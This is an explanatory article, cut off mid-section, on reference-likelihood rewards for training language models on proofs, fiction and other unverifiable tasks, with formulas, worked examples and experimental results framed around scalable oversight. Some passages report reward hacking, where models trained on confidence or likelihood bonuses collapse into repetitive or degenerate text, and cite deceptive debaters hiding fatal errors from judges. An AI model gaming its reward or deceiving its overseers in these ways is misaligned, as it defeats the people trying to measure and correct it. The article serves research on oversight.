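# Reference-likelihood rewards as oversight for tasks without verifiers

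## How a human-written answer becomes a reward

A reference-likelihood reward is a training signal that scores a language model's reasoning by how probable it makes a known answer, usually one that a person wrote. The model reads a question and writes out its reasoning. The training program then places the known answer after the reasoning, where the model's own answer would have gone, and calculates the probability that a language model gives it. The higher this probability, the higher the reward. Nobody has to mark the model's own answer, so researchers have proposed the method for mathematical proofs, stories and other work that no program can mark.

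### Policies, traces and the things that score them

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities to make rewarded outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it writes a *trace*, the reasoning that comes before the answer (often called a "chain of thought" in the literature), and then the answer.

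Training needs a way to turn that output into a number, the reward. In mathematics and programming, this is usually a *verifier*, an automatic procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exact answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as examples. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) credit training on such rewards with substantial gains in both fields in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*.

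Most work has no verifier. There is no unit test for a short story, and a proof in ordinary prose must be translated into a formal language before a proof checker can check it. The usual substitute is a *judge*, a person or model that reads an answer and assesses its quality. Yang and colleagues note that model judges' scores remain proxies for what the trainer cares about, and that people cannot keep up with the volume and length of what models now write.

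A reference-likelihood reward needs a *reference*, which is an answer, proof or chapter that existed before training and serves as the target. It uses no verifier or judge during training. Human judgment enters once, when people write and choose the reference, and the program then uses the same reference to score every trace the policy tries.

The policy does not learn from a reward in isolation. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several traces for the same prompt, and the update depends on how far each trace's reward $r_i$ lies from the average of the group of $G$ traces:

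$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This quantity is the *advantage*. The update makes traces with a positive advantage more probable and traces with a negative one less probable. The related leave-one-out method compares each trace with the mean of the others and skips the division. In both methods, only differences between traces for the same prompt count. Uniformly low scores on a hard prompt therefore don't lower the advantages of its traces. If every trace for a prompt scores the same, all their advantages are zero and the update favors none of them.

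### Four ways to read the reward off a reference

Write $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the trace and $a^\star$ for a reference of $n$ tokens. The model whose probabilities the program reads is the *scorer*, written $\pi$; it may be the policy itself or a frozen copy. The probability it gives the whole reference is a product over tokens, each one conditioned on everything before it:

$$\pi(a^\star \mid x,z)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a^\star_t \mid x,z,a^\star_{<t})$$

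This reward takes little compute. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, point out that it needs only one pass of the model over the reference and no sampled answer. The splice is simple in a typical version, described in *GeneralThinker* (2026), which keeps everything the policy wrote before the box that holds its final answer, puts the correct answer in the box, and feeds the altered text back to the policy. Only the join is tricky, because characters from the trace and the answer can merge into a single token. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid this by ending the trace one character early, inside the marker that opens the answer, where standard vocabularies guarantee a token boundary.

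A product of many numbers below 1 shrinks fast, so it is often easier to work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A related measure, *perplexity*, averages the log-probability over tokens and undoes the logarithm, which makes references of different lengths comparable:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(a^\star \mid x,z)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi(a^\star_t \mid x,z,a^\star_{<t})\right)$$

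Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 1 means the scorer assigned every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means it did as well, on average, as guessing between two equally likely tokens at each step.

The *log-probability reward* is the plainest of the four:

$$R_{\log}=\log \pi(a^\star \mid x,z)$$

Kwiatkowski and colleagues favour the summed log-likelihood of the reference partly because models maximize the same quantity in pretraining. They also test a version divided by the reference's length $n$, because longer references otherwise produce rewards of larger magnitude. Under GRPO, this division does not change the advantage, since the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. In the leave-one-out method they use, it changes how much weight each prompt carries.

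The *probability reward*, which Zhou and colleagues call VeriFree, leaves the logarithm out:

$$R_{\mathrm{prob}}=\pi(a^\star \mid x,z)$$

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, object that a product over tokens is too jumpy. In their example, two traces give a three-token reference the probabilities (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The difference might be no more than a synonym in the first position, yet the second product is five times the first. They average the token probabilities instead, which moves the score only from 0.537 to 0.550. They then subtract the score that the same reference gets with no trace at all, and clip the result to lie between 0 and 1:

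$$R_{\mathrm{RLPR}}=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a^\star_t \mid x,z,a^\star_{<t})-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a^\star_t \mid x,a^\star_{<t}),\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The last of the four comes from fiction. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a model to plan the next chapter of a novel, with the published chapter as the reference. Their reward, VR-CLI (Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement), starts from the percentage by which the policy's writing lowers the chapter's perplexity:

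$$I=\left[1-\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(a^\star \mid x,z)}{\mathrm{PPL}(a^\star \mid x)}\right]\times 100$$

This method differs from the others in its scorer and in how it converts the percentage improvement into a reward. The scorer is a copy of the policy frozen at the start of training, and it is given only the detailed plan that concludes the trace, so $z$ here stands for that plan. An improvement below 0.05% gives a reward of 0, one from 0.05% up to 1% gives 0.5, one from 1% up to 2% gives 0.9, and one of 2% or more gives 1.

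RLPR and VR-CLI both compare how probable the reference is with the trace and without it. The increase due to the trace is the *likelihood gain*, which is the natural way to define "progress toward the reference".

### A three-token example

Suppose a reference has three tokens. Without a trace, the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. After a certain trace, it gives them 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, which raises the probability of the whole reference from 0.05 to 0.24.

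| Quantity | Without the trace | With the trace | Reward for the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −3.00 | −1.43 | −1.43 (a gain of 1.57 nats) |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.23 after the subtraction |
| Perplexity (VR-CLI) | 2.71 | 1.61 | 41% improvement, which earns 1 |

All four measures show that the trace helped, but they attribute different shares of the gain to each token. The third token's probability did not change, so it contributes nothing on any measure. The first token, which rose from 0.2 to 0.6, accounts for 1.10 of the 1.57 nats, and the second accounts for 0.47. That is a 70:30 split, compared with 57:43 for the mean token probability. The change in log probability depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so the same absolute increase counts for more when the token started out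 unlikely. Raising a token from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 nats but barely changes an average of probabilities.

A figure like 41% is easier to reach over three tokens than over a chapter, which is why Gurung and Lapata give the full reward once the improvement reaches 2%. Before training, the plans from their 7-billion-parameter model gave an average improvement of −0.06%, meaning they raised perplexity and made the real chapter very slightly less likely. A 2% improvement is larger than it sounds, because over a 2,000-token chapter it comes to about 40 nats.

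Suppose the policy wrote three more traces for the same prompt, and the reference's probabilities after these traces are 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03. Subtracting the group's mean from the log-probability rewards leaves +1.04, +0.35, −0.35 and −1.04, which are evenly spaced because each trace gives the reference half the probability that the previous one did. Doing the same with the probability rewards leaves +0.13, +0.01, −0.05 and −0.08. The second trace's probability reward is barely above the average, even though that trace more than doubled the reference's probability compared with having no trace.

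Neither calculation used the no-trace score of 0.05. That score is the same for all four traces, so subtracting it from each would make no difference once the group's mean is subtracted. In group-relative training, rewarding the log-probability is therefore equivalent to rewarding the likelihood gain in nats. The no-trace score matters only when a method clips or thresholds the gain. RLPR's clip gives zero reward to every trace that does no better than having no trace, however bad it is, and VR-CLI's lowest threshold does much the same.

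With unclipped rewards, even when every trace in a group makes the correct answer less likely, the update still reinforces any trace that scores above the group's average. Such groups are not rare. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, for long-form answers, their untrained models gave the correct answer a higher probability directly after the question than after a trace.

The logarithm and the plain probability differ more for long references than for any example in the table. If the reference had 300 tokens with the same pattern of probabilities, its probability after the good trace would be $0.24^{100}$, or about $10^{-62}$. Its log-probability would be −143, which a training program can work with. Kwiatkowski and colleagues expected the probability reward to stop producing any learning when probabilities are this small, and on long answers it did.

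### The two-part gradient, and how far this is imitation

When the policy is its own scorer, training can raise the reward by two routes: better traces, or a policy that gives the reference more probability after whatever trace it has written. The mathematics keeps these apart. The expected reward is a sum over traces of the trace's probability times its reward, and the policy's parameters $\theta$ appear in both factors. By the product rule,

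$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[R_\theta(z)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[R_\theta(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)+\nabla_\theta R_\theta(z)\right]$$

and putting in the log-probability reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)+\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x,z)\right]$$

The left term, which we call the trace part, is ordinary reinforcement learning. It changes the probability of each trace according to its reward. The rewards are log-probabilities, which are never positive, so using them directly would push every trace down, though good traces less than bad ones. In practice, the program replaces the reward in this term with the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline that does not depend on the trace. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise and gives the better traces a positive sign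 without changing the expected gradient.

The term on the right is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which means training a model directly to reproduce the references. It differs from standard SFT only in that the policy's own trace sits between the prompt and the reference. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that without the trace, the whole gradient reduces to plain SFT.

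The formula comes from latent-variable modelling, a branch of statistics that explains observed data by hidden causes. *Language Models Are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) treats the reasoning trace as the hidden variable and rewards it with the log-probability of the known answer, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The paper calls this method LaTRO and describes it as self-rewarding, although the known answer comes from the dataset.

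Training on this reward is partly imitation. The SFT part imitates the reference answers directly, and the methods weight it very differently. The trace part, which plain SFT lacks, works on text that isn't in the references. The policy has to generate its own traces, and the trace part reinforces those that make the human-written answer more likely.

The log-probability reward gives the SFT part a weight of 1 for every trace, good or bad. Zhou and colleagues think this teaches the policy to disregard its own reasoning. In their example, a trace about apples concludes that 7 are left when the correct answer is 6, and the SFT part still trains the policy to write "6" after that trace. Under the probability reward, the product rule gives the SFT part a weight of $\pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x,z)$, so a trace that makes the reference improbable contributes little. In the three-token example, the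 best trace would have a weight of 0.24 and the worst 0.03. However, the argument from Zhou and colleagues is a hypothesis about training. A drawback of the probability weighting is that a reference with a low probability after every trace, as nearly any long one has, gets almost no training signal from the SFT part.

Tang and colleagues make the weight adjustable in their method, JEPO. Values between 0 and 0.01 tended to work for short mathematical answers, and values of about 1 for longer ones. JEPO also changes the reward slightly by averaging the reference's probability over the group before taking the logarithm, because the average of the logarithms understates how probable the reference is. For the four traces above, the average of the logarithms is −2.47 and the logarithm of the average is −2.18.

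VR-CLI has no SFT part. Its scorer is frozen, so $\nabla_\theta R_\theta(z)$ is zero and the policy never trains on the novelist's sentences. It learns only to write plans that make those sentences more probable under the scorer. RLPR also drops the separate SFT term, but it applies the reward to the policy's entire response. If a trace makes the reference probable, the update reinforces the trace and whatever answer the policy wrote after it.

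### Against answer matching

The probability reward has an exact relation to the verifier it replaces. Suppose the verifier is the strictest possible one, which pays 1 if the policy's answer $a$ is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. After a given trace, the expected payment is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,z)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{a=a^\star\}\right]=\pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x,z)$$

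which is the probability reward. Zhou and colleagues use this identity to derive their method and prove that its gradient estimates are never noisier than the verifier's. The reason is that the verifier has to wait for a lucky sample. After the best trace in the example, a matching verifier pays 1 about a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, while the probability reward is 0.24 every time. For the whole group of four traces, with one sampled answer each, there is a 61% chance that no answer matches. All four rewards are then zero, and so are the advantages. The probability reward still ranks the traces.

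Real verifiers are more lenient than that, which can give them an advantage over the probability reward. If the reference is 8/5, a decent mathematical checker also accepts 1.6, but the probability reward credits only the string in the dataset. Tang and colleagues explain that fixing this would require adding up the probabilities of every acceptable answer, which means listing them all. They conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning is the better choice where a good verifier exists. Until someone finds an efficient way to compute that sum, a trace that leads naturally to "1.6" will tend to earn less reward than one that leads to "8/5", and the policy will learn the reference's phrasing along with its content.

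Verifiers can also reject correct answers. Yu and colleagues show a correct free-form answer that both a rule-based checker and a verifier model reject. They argue that averaged token probabilities handle varied wording better, since an answer that partly matches the reference can still receive some reward. Whether that holds against good verifier models is a question for the discussion of judges.

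The identity is a bit absurd for long references. The probability reward for a 300-token proof is the chance that the policy reproduces it word for word, which nobody wants or expects. The log-probability reward avoids this problem because it measures how likely the reference is under the scorer and is no longer interpreted as a success rate.

### Against rewarding a model's confidence in its own answer

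A different family of rewards looks almost the same on paper. These use the probability that a model gives to its *own* output:

$$R_{\mathrm{self}}=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y$ is whatever the policy wrote. The product has the same form as before, with $y$ in place of $a^\star$, and the vocabulary of the field makes the two easy to confuse: Yu and colleagues call their reward "intrinsic" even though a reference supplies the target. The substitution matters a great deal. A policy can raise the probability of its own output by changing the output. It cannot change the reference.

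Rewards for confidence work for a while. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with five rewards that use no correct answers, and early on the majority-vote version matched training on true answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The most stable settings they found delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the raw probability of the output made answers ever shorter, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewards that averaged over tokens produced repetition. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time, only 3 switched between right and wrong; for the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer. They also prove a convergence result showing that such rewards sharpen the model's initial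 preferences, which helps when those preferences are right. They put rewards drawn from existing text in a separate class, arguing that the text supplies a truth independent of the model's state.

Another experiment shows the same weakness outside mathematics. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that combine a request with constraints a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. Rewarding only the constraints does not train a model to answer the request, so they tried adding a small bonus for responses to which a frozen copy of the original model assigned high probability given the request alone. During training with this bonus, Qwen3-1.7B's response quality, rated by GPT-5.6 Sol on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Average length rose from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the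 share of distinct two-token sequences dropped from 0.713 to 0.177. The model had learned to repeat itself because repeated text is very predictable.

The bonus did not cause all of that drop. Training on the verifier alone had already lowered quality to 2.16, with short responses averaging 152 tokens. Adding the bonus did not restore quality, and the responses still neglected the request, though in a different way. Quality was 4.01 with a revised bonus, which applied only when a response's likelihood stayed within a range set by the original model's own responses. Responses above that range lost their entire reward.

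Because the scorer in this experiment was frozen, the policy could only have earned the bonus through the text it chose, not by inflating its own estimates. A reference-likelihood reward scores text that is fixed in advance, so repetition in the trace raises the reward only if it makes the reference answer more probable. *OPERA* (2026), which ranks the traces in a group by the perplexity of the reference, relies on this argument to rule out empty babble. The argument seems right, but it only shows that the policy can't change the answer being scored. The policy still writes the trace, and any text that raises the reference's probability will earn the reward, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

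## Three things "extending oversight" can mean

A reference-likelihood reward is available wherever someone has written an answer, so it is easy to describe as an extension of human oversight. That phrase has at least three meanings, and a method can extend oversight in one sense but not in another.

*Coverage* is the range of tasks on which a trainer can compute the signal at all. It is the most obvious strength of reference-likelihood rewards. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that the target can be any continuation of a prompt in existing text, not just an answer to a question.

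*Accuracy* is how well the signal tracks quality. Group-relative training uses only the differences between rewards, so a natural measure is how often the signal prefers the better of two attempts. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be two traces that the policy writes for the same prompt, and let $q(z)$ be the quality of the answer that follows trace $z$. Then accuracy is

$$\Pr\left[R(z_1)>R(z_2)\ \middle|\ q(z_1)>q(z_2)\right]$$

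and a coin flip would score one half.

*Reach* is the same probability over a narrower set of pairs, those in which the better answer beats anything the overseers could have written. If $q_H$ is the quality of their best answer, reach is

$$\Pr\left[R(z_1)>R(z_2)\ \middle|\ q(z_1)>q(z_2),\ q(z_1)>q_H\right]$$

Coverage does not imply accuracy. For example, a program can reward any essay for its length, but length is a poor measure of quality.

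Accuracy does not imply reach either. Suppose a program scores essays by comparing them with a model essay that deserves a mark of 70, taking one point off 100 for each mark of difference. Essays that deserve 40, 55 and 68 score 70, 85 and 98, so the program ranks every pair of essays below the model essay's level correctly. But an essay that deserves 90 scores only 80, less than the essays that deserve 55 and 68, so the program ranks only one of the three pairs that include the best essay correctly. Reference-likelihood rewards are less crude than this, but whether they also fail above the level of their references has to be tested.

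An oversight signal can become less accurate well before the model surpasses its overseers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. One verifier, which worked without a reference, caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% as the model got stronger. An accuracy figure therefore describes how a signal performs on the answers it was tested on, and training changes the answers the model gives.

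### No verifier, or nobody who can tell

Tang and colleagues define data as *unverifiable* if no reasonably simple automatic procedure can check the answer. They concede that the boundary is often blurry in practice. It also moves as tools improve. For example, Gupta and Joshi mention a pipeline that translates answers into formal mathematics and then tries to prove them. When the pipeline accepts an answer, the answer is correct 84.5% of the time.

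This definition depends only on whether a program can check the answer, not on whether a person can judge it. A poem is unverifiable in this sense, yet readers have opinions about poems and can often explain them. Conversely, a proof checker can confirm a formal proof that is too long for anyone to read. The hard case for oversight is a task where no program can check the answer and no person can tell whether it is good. "Unverifiable" covers both this case and poems, but people can judge poems, so success on them is weak evidence about the hard case.

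*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses three tasks that differ in how hard it is to check an answer. In Countdown, where the model must combine four whole numbers to make 24, checking an answer takes seconds, though finding one can take much longer. In the set of harder mathematics problems, checking an answer often means solving the problem from scratch. Poetry has no objective check, so the paper uses GPT-5 as a judge for evaluation.

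They attribute the lack of verifiers partly to criteria that are hard to specify and partly to the wide variation among acceptable answers. A reference addresses only the first problem. A novelist can write a good chapter without being able to state what makes it good, and the reward doesn't require them to. But a single chapter gives little information about the other good chapters the novelist could have written.

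### Writing a good answer or recognizing one

People can oversee a model by *demonstration*, which means writing a good answer for it to learn from, or by *judgment*, which means looking at its answer and saying how good it is. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, explain the difference with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They replace the person with a fast algorithm $H$. If $H$ has to answer a question $q$ itself, the output is $H(q)$, and it can settle only questions that a computer can answer quickly, the class called P. If $H$ only has to check, the model can look for a solution $x$ that passes:

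$$\exists x.\ H(q,x)$$

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one is slow. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P.

Demonstration corresponds to P. According to Irving and colleagues, a model that learns from demonstrations can correct its teachers' unsystematic errors but can't otherwise go beyond its training data. Judgment corresponds to NP and lets a model do things no person can do, as long as a person can recognize success. Their example is a robot's backflip, which a person can easily recognize even when the robot's controls are too unnatural for them to demonstrate one.

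Reference-likelihood rewards are oversight by demonstration. They are slightly confusing to classify because they use reinforcement learning, which Irving and colleagues pair with judgment, and because the policy does search over traces. But a trace is rewarded for making $H(q)$, the answer somebody already wrote, more probable. Nobody looks at the trace or at the policy's own answer, so the human contribution ends when the author finishes the reference.

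Some judgment may come before that point. Cai and colleagues give highly upvoted Stack Exchange answers as an example of plentiful demonstrations, and every upvote is a judgment. But the voters were judging other people's answers, and a trainer can't tell from their votes whether the model has found a better one.

#### Is recognizing really easier?

If recognizing a good answer is generally easier than producing one, oversight by demonstration has people do the harder task. Jan Leike makes the fullest case for that premise in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which defends OpenAI's research strategy at the time. Leike's examples include sports fans who can see who is winning, shoppers who can compare phones they could never build, and employers who can assess work in far less time than it takes to do.

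Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees considered the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. If each committee accepted about a quarter of papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. The example therefore supports the claim that reviewers pick up some signal in little time, but not the stronger claim that they can tell good research from bad.

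Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is your signature. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether an encrypted file contains one. Answers designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, and code is harder to evaluate if it isn't safe to run. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) adds essays, which can take longer to fact-check than to write.

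Experiments before Leike's essay had already demonstrated the problem of deception. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report tests in which people argued opposite sides of physics questions before a human judge. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, goes further, arguing that verification is usually hard even when nobody is trying to deceive. In his view, most household goods have flaws that make their owners' lives worse, but buyers miss them because they don't know what to look for. Wentworth says even choosing a fridge is not an NP problem, because a buyer can't write down the test the right fridge has to pass.

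Commenters on the post disagreed about how much follows from it. One replied that a buyer with little time can still do well by choosing among products, even if a long investigation would reveal possible improvements. Another pointed out that a reviewer can send back anything too hard to follow, which leaves only the flaws that the reviewer confidently overlooks. The disagreement seems to be about those flaws. Judgment works well when bad answers look bad or at least doubtful, but nobody has a good estimate of how often they look fine.

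The consequences of using references depend on the task. When recognizing a good answer is much easier than producing one, relying on references fails to exploit that gap, a complaint Leike makes about a different training scheme based on imitation. When checking an answer takes as much work as solving the problem, as with Cai and colleagues' harder mathematics, writing a reference takes about as much work as judging one attempt, and the trainer can reuse it for every later attempt. Wei similarly describes an answer key as work done in advance that makes later checking trivial. An answer key helps less when many answers are acceptable. In Wei's example, a list of famous Dutch soccer players would help check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but it wouldn't settle every case.

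As a commenter on Wentworth's post observed, authors have one advantage over judges in that they can stay within the part of a subject they understand, while judges have to check whatever work they are given.

### Four test tasks

These distinctions are easier to apply to specific tasks. The four below range from one that ordinary training nearly handles to one where both references and judges may fail.

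| Task | Is there a reference? | Are there several good answers? | Who could tell which of two answers is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chemistry answer | Yes, in textbooks and exam keys | One fact, in many wordings | Any chemist; a program, with many errors |
| Mathematical proof | Yes, if someone has proved the theorem | Yes, sometimes by unrelated methods | Specialists; a proof checker can tell whether a formal version is valid |
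| A novel's next chapter | Yes, if the novel already has one | Yes, without any clear limit | Readers, who only partly agree |
| Research plan beyond current expertise | No good one | Probably | Perhaps nobody until someone carries it out |

If the question is which gas forms when zinc dissolves in hydrochloric acid and the reference is "hydrogen", "H₂" is just as good an answer. Programs often fail to recognize such equivalents. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% on general science questions. A reference-likelihood reward has coverage here and should have reasonable accuracy, because every good answer states the same fact, although the reward may still score one wording higher. Reach barely matters, since no answer is better than "hydrogen". It would matter if the reference were a measurement, such as the yield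 of a reaction, because a laboratory can measure a yield that no chemist could have predicted.

A task can lack a verifier even when some people are competent to judge it. Tang and colleagues, for example, treat prose proofs as unverifiable because only experts can assess them. Coverage is good for theorems that people have already proved. Accuracy is less certain, because a trace that leads to a valid proof by contradiction may do little to raise the probability of a reference proof that uses induction.

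A proof checker has almost the opposite strengths. It handles only formal proofs, but it accepts any valid one, whether or not a mathematician could have found it, and it works on theorems that have no reference. It certifies only the formal statement, so somebody has to check that the statement matches the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements that inflated scores and unprovable ones that lowered them.

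People can judge the next chapter of a novel, but they do not agree very well. Gurung and Lapata recruited annotators who worked in creative writing and found only "fair" agreement between them on a standard measure. They also tested accuracy directly by comparing the likelihood gain from a plan with people's preferences between the resulting chapters. The rank correlation was 0.33 over 60 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Disagreement between readers limits how high any such correlation could go, so 0.33 may somewhat understate the signal's accuracy. The model also received a synopsis of the coming chapter, about 7% of the chapter's length, which rules out many continuations that a reader might have liked. Accuracy could be lower without the synopsis.

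That experiment provides little evidence about reach, because the model was still well below the level of the people who wrote its references. In early tests, annotators almost always preferred the published chapter to the model's, so Gurung and Lapata stopped collecting those comparisons.

The research plan is the case that people worried about advanced AI usually have in mind. By definition, no current expert can write a good reference for it. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike says that paying people for answers works until tasks get too hard, which they eventually will. People may still be able to judge answers after they can no longer write them, but judging gets hard too. Wei's example is a proposal to eat only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to state and would take years to test. Leike's 2022 essay describes a model that designs a drug by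 predicting human biology in detail but can't explain its reasons. Even with AI assistance, experts could not tell whether the drug was safe without human trials, and the trials would miss very slow side effects.

Some parts of a plan may be easier to assess than the whole, as Joe Carlsmith suggests about alignment research in a talk on automating it. People could judge those parts or write references for them. For the whole plan, a trainer could still use the best existing plan as the reference and score every trace, but the score would measure progress toward a plan the experts already had.

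## Whether the signal improves work that no program can mark

A reward that ranks traces fairly well may still fail to produce a better model, because training changes the traces and the policy may learn an easier way to raise its score than reasoning better. Testing this requires training a model on long human-written answers and comparing it with a simpler alternative, usually the untrained model or SFT on the same references. Tang et al. and Kwiatkowski et al. did this with mathematical proofs, and Gurung and Lapata did it with novels. The results are mixed and depend heavily on how each team measured success.

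### Mathematics that a checker can partly mark

Some of the clearest evidence in the method's favour comes from an intermediate case. Tang and colleagues took about 22,000 problems from Numina, a public collection of mathematics questions with solutions. They kept a tenth for testing and trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the rest. Their verifier was Sympy, a computer-algebra program that can confirm that two short expressions are equal, but it could not handle at least 40% of the examples. One reference answer is the statement $\forall x\in\mathbb{R},\ x^2+(a-1)x+1\ge 0$, which a model could write correctly in several forms that Sympy fails to match.

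They compared JEPO, their version of the log-probability reward, with ordinary reinforcement learning that takes its rewards from Sympy's checks. JEPO can use the reference for every problem. They also tried combining the two. The policy writes four answers to each problem. If Sympy accepts at least one, they make the ordinary update, and otherwise they use JEPO. Nobody has to label the uncheckable problems in advance. This rule also applies JEPO to checkable problems that are too hard for the policy, where four wrong answers would otherwise get equal rewards and produce no update.

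On Sympy's scoring, ordinary reinforcement learning improved slightly faster than JEPO, as expected, since it trains on that score. For a fairer measure, Tang and colleagues used a Llama 70B model to judge, by a majority of five votes, whether each answer Sympy had rejected matched the reference. This raised measured accuracy by about 25%. With the judge included, JEPO and the combination learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning and finished slightly ahead, with the clearest gap on the problems Sympy could not check. The judge was not used in training, so the result is evidence about correctness and not just about the training signal.

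The gap was modest, partly because ordinary reinforcement learning also improved on the uncheckable problems. Practice on problems with a usable reward seems to carry over to the others. The answers were also short, and a mathematician could tell at once whether most of them matched the reference, though software had difficulty doing so. The experiment is good evidence that references can provide a reward where a verifier can't check the answer, but it is weaker evidence for page-long proofs, which are a different kind of task.

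### Proofs and long instructions

For that task, Tang and colleagues extracted about 58,000 proofs from Numina and trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They had no verifier to compare against, so they used SFT on the same proofs as the baseline. They measured the log-probability of held-out reference proofs, averaging the probability over four traces before taking the logarithm. At both sizes, JEPO scored higher than SFT after the same number of passes through the data, and it levelled off at a higher value.

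Much of the improvement came from the SFT part of the gradient. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.01 slowed progress sharply, and removing it made the likelihood level off at a worse value. In short-answer mathematics, by contrast, small weights had worked best. The paper suggests that a trace for a short problem contains the whole solution, so the answer follows almost automatically, whereas a trace for a proof is more like an outline, and the model still has to learn to write the proof.

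In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues reported a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on about 50,000 Numina proofs and, in separate runs, on about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long answers. They held back 1,000 examples from each set for evaluation. The table gives the results for Llama. Log-probabilities are per token, and closer to zero is better.

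| Training signal | Proofs: log-probability | Proofs: trace length | Alpaca: log-probability | Alpaca: trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | −1.2871 | 474 | −1.3493 | 134 |
| Probability | −1.2859 | 470 | −1.5772 | 59 |
| Mean token probability | −1.1157 | 9 | −0.9513 | 9 |
| Log-probability | −1.1124 | 9 | −0.9397 | 14 |
| JEPO | −1.1104 | 34 | −0.9443 | 15 |
| SFT, no trace | −1.1127 | 5 | −0.9381 | 5 |

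The trace lengths include formatting markers, which account for all 5 tokens in the SFT row.

#### Why the probability reward learned nothing

On proofs, the probability reward left the model almost exactly where it started. The arithmetic shows why. At −1.11 nats per token, the probability of a 500-token proof is

$$\pi(a^\star\mid x,z)=e^{-1.11\times 500}=e^{-555}\approx 10^{-241}$$

Suppose the policy finds a much better trace that raises the log-probability of every token in the proof by 0.1 nats. The proof becomes $e^{50}$ times more probable, a factor of about $5\times10^{21}$, but its probability is still only about $10^{-219}$. The leave-one-out method that Kwiatkowski and colleagues used scales the update by the difference between two such numbers. The same improvement raises the log-probability reward from −555 to −505.

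GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which could in principle magnify these tiny differences. But 32-bit arithmetic, which is common in training programs, rounds anything below about $10^{-45}$ to zero, leaving no differences to magnify. Even without rounding, the best trace in each group would usually get nearly all the credit, because the other probabilities would be negligible by comparison.

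Results were less consistent on Alpaca, where training on the probability reward made Llama worse and Qwen somewhat better, from −1.3968 to −1.2982. One possible reason is that the policy learned mainly from the minority of answers short enough to have a usable probability. The mean token probability avoids this problem because averaging over 500 tokens doesn't make the value tiny. It performed similarly to the log-probability reward on both datasets.

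#### The disappearing trace

Training with the log-probability reward raised the log-probability of proofs by 0.17 nats per token over the untrained model, or about 87 nats over 500 tokens. SFT raised it by almost the same amount without any reasoning trace. The two methods differed by 0.0003 nats per token, or 0.15 nats over the whole proof.

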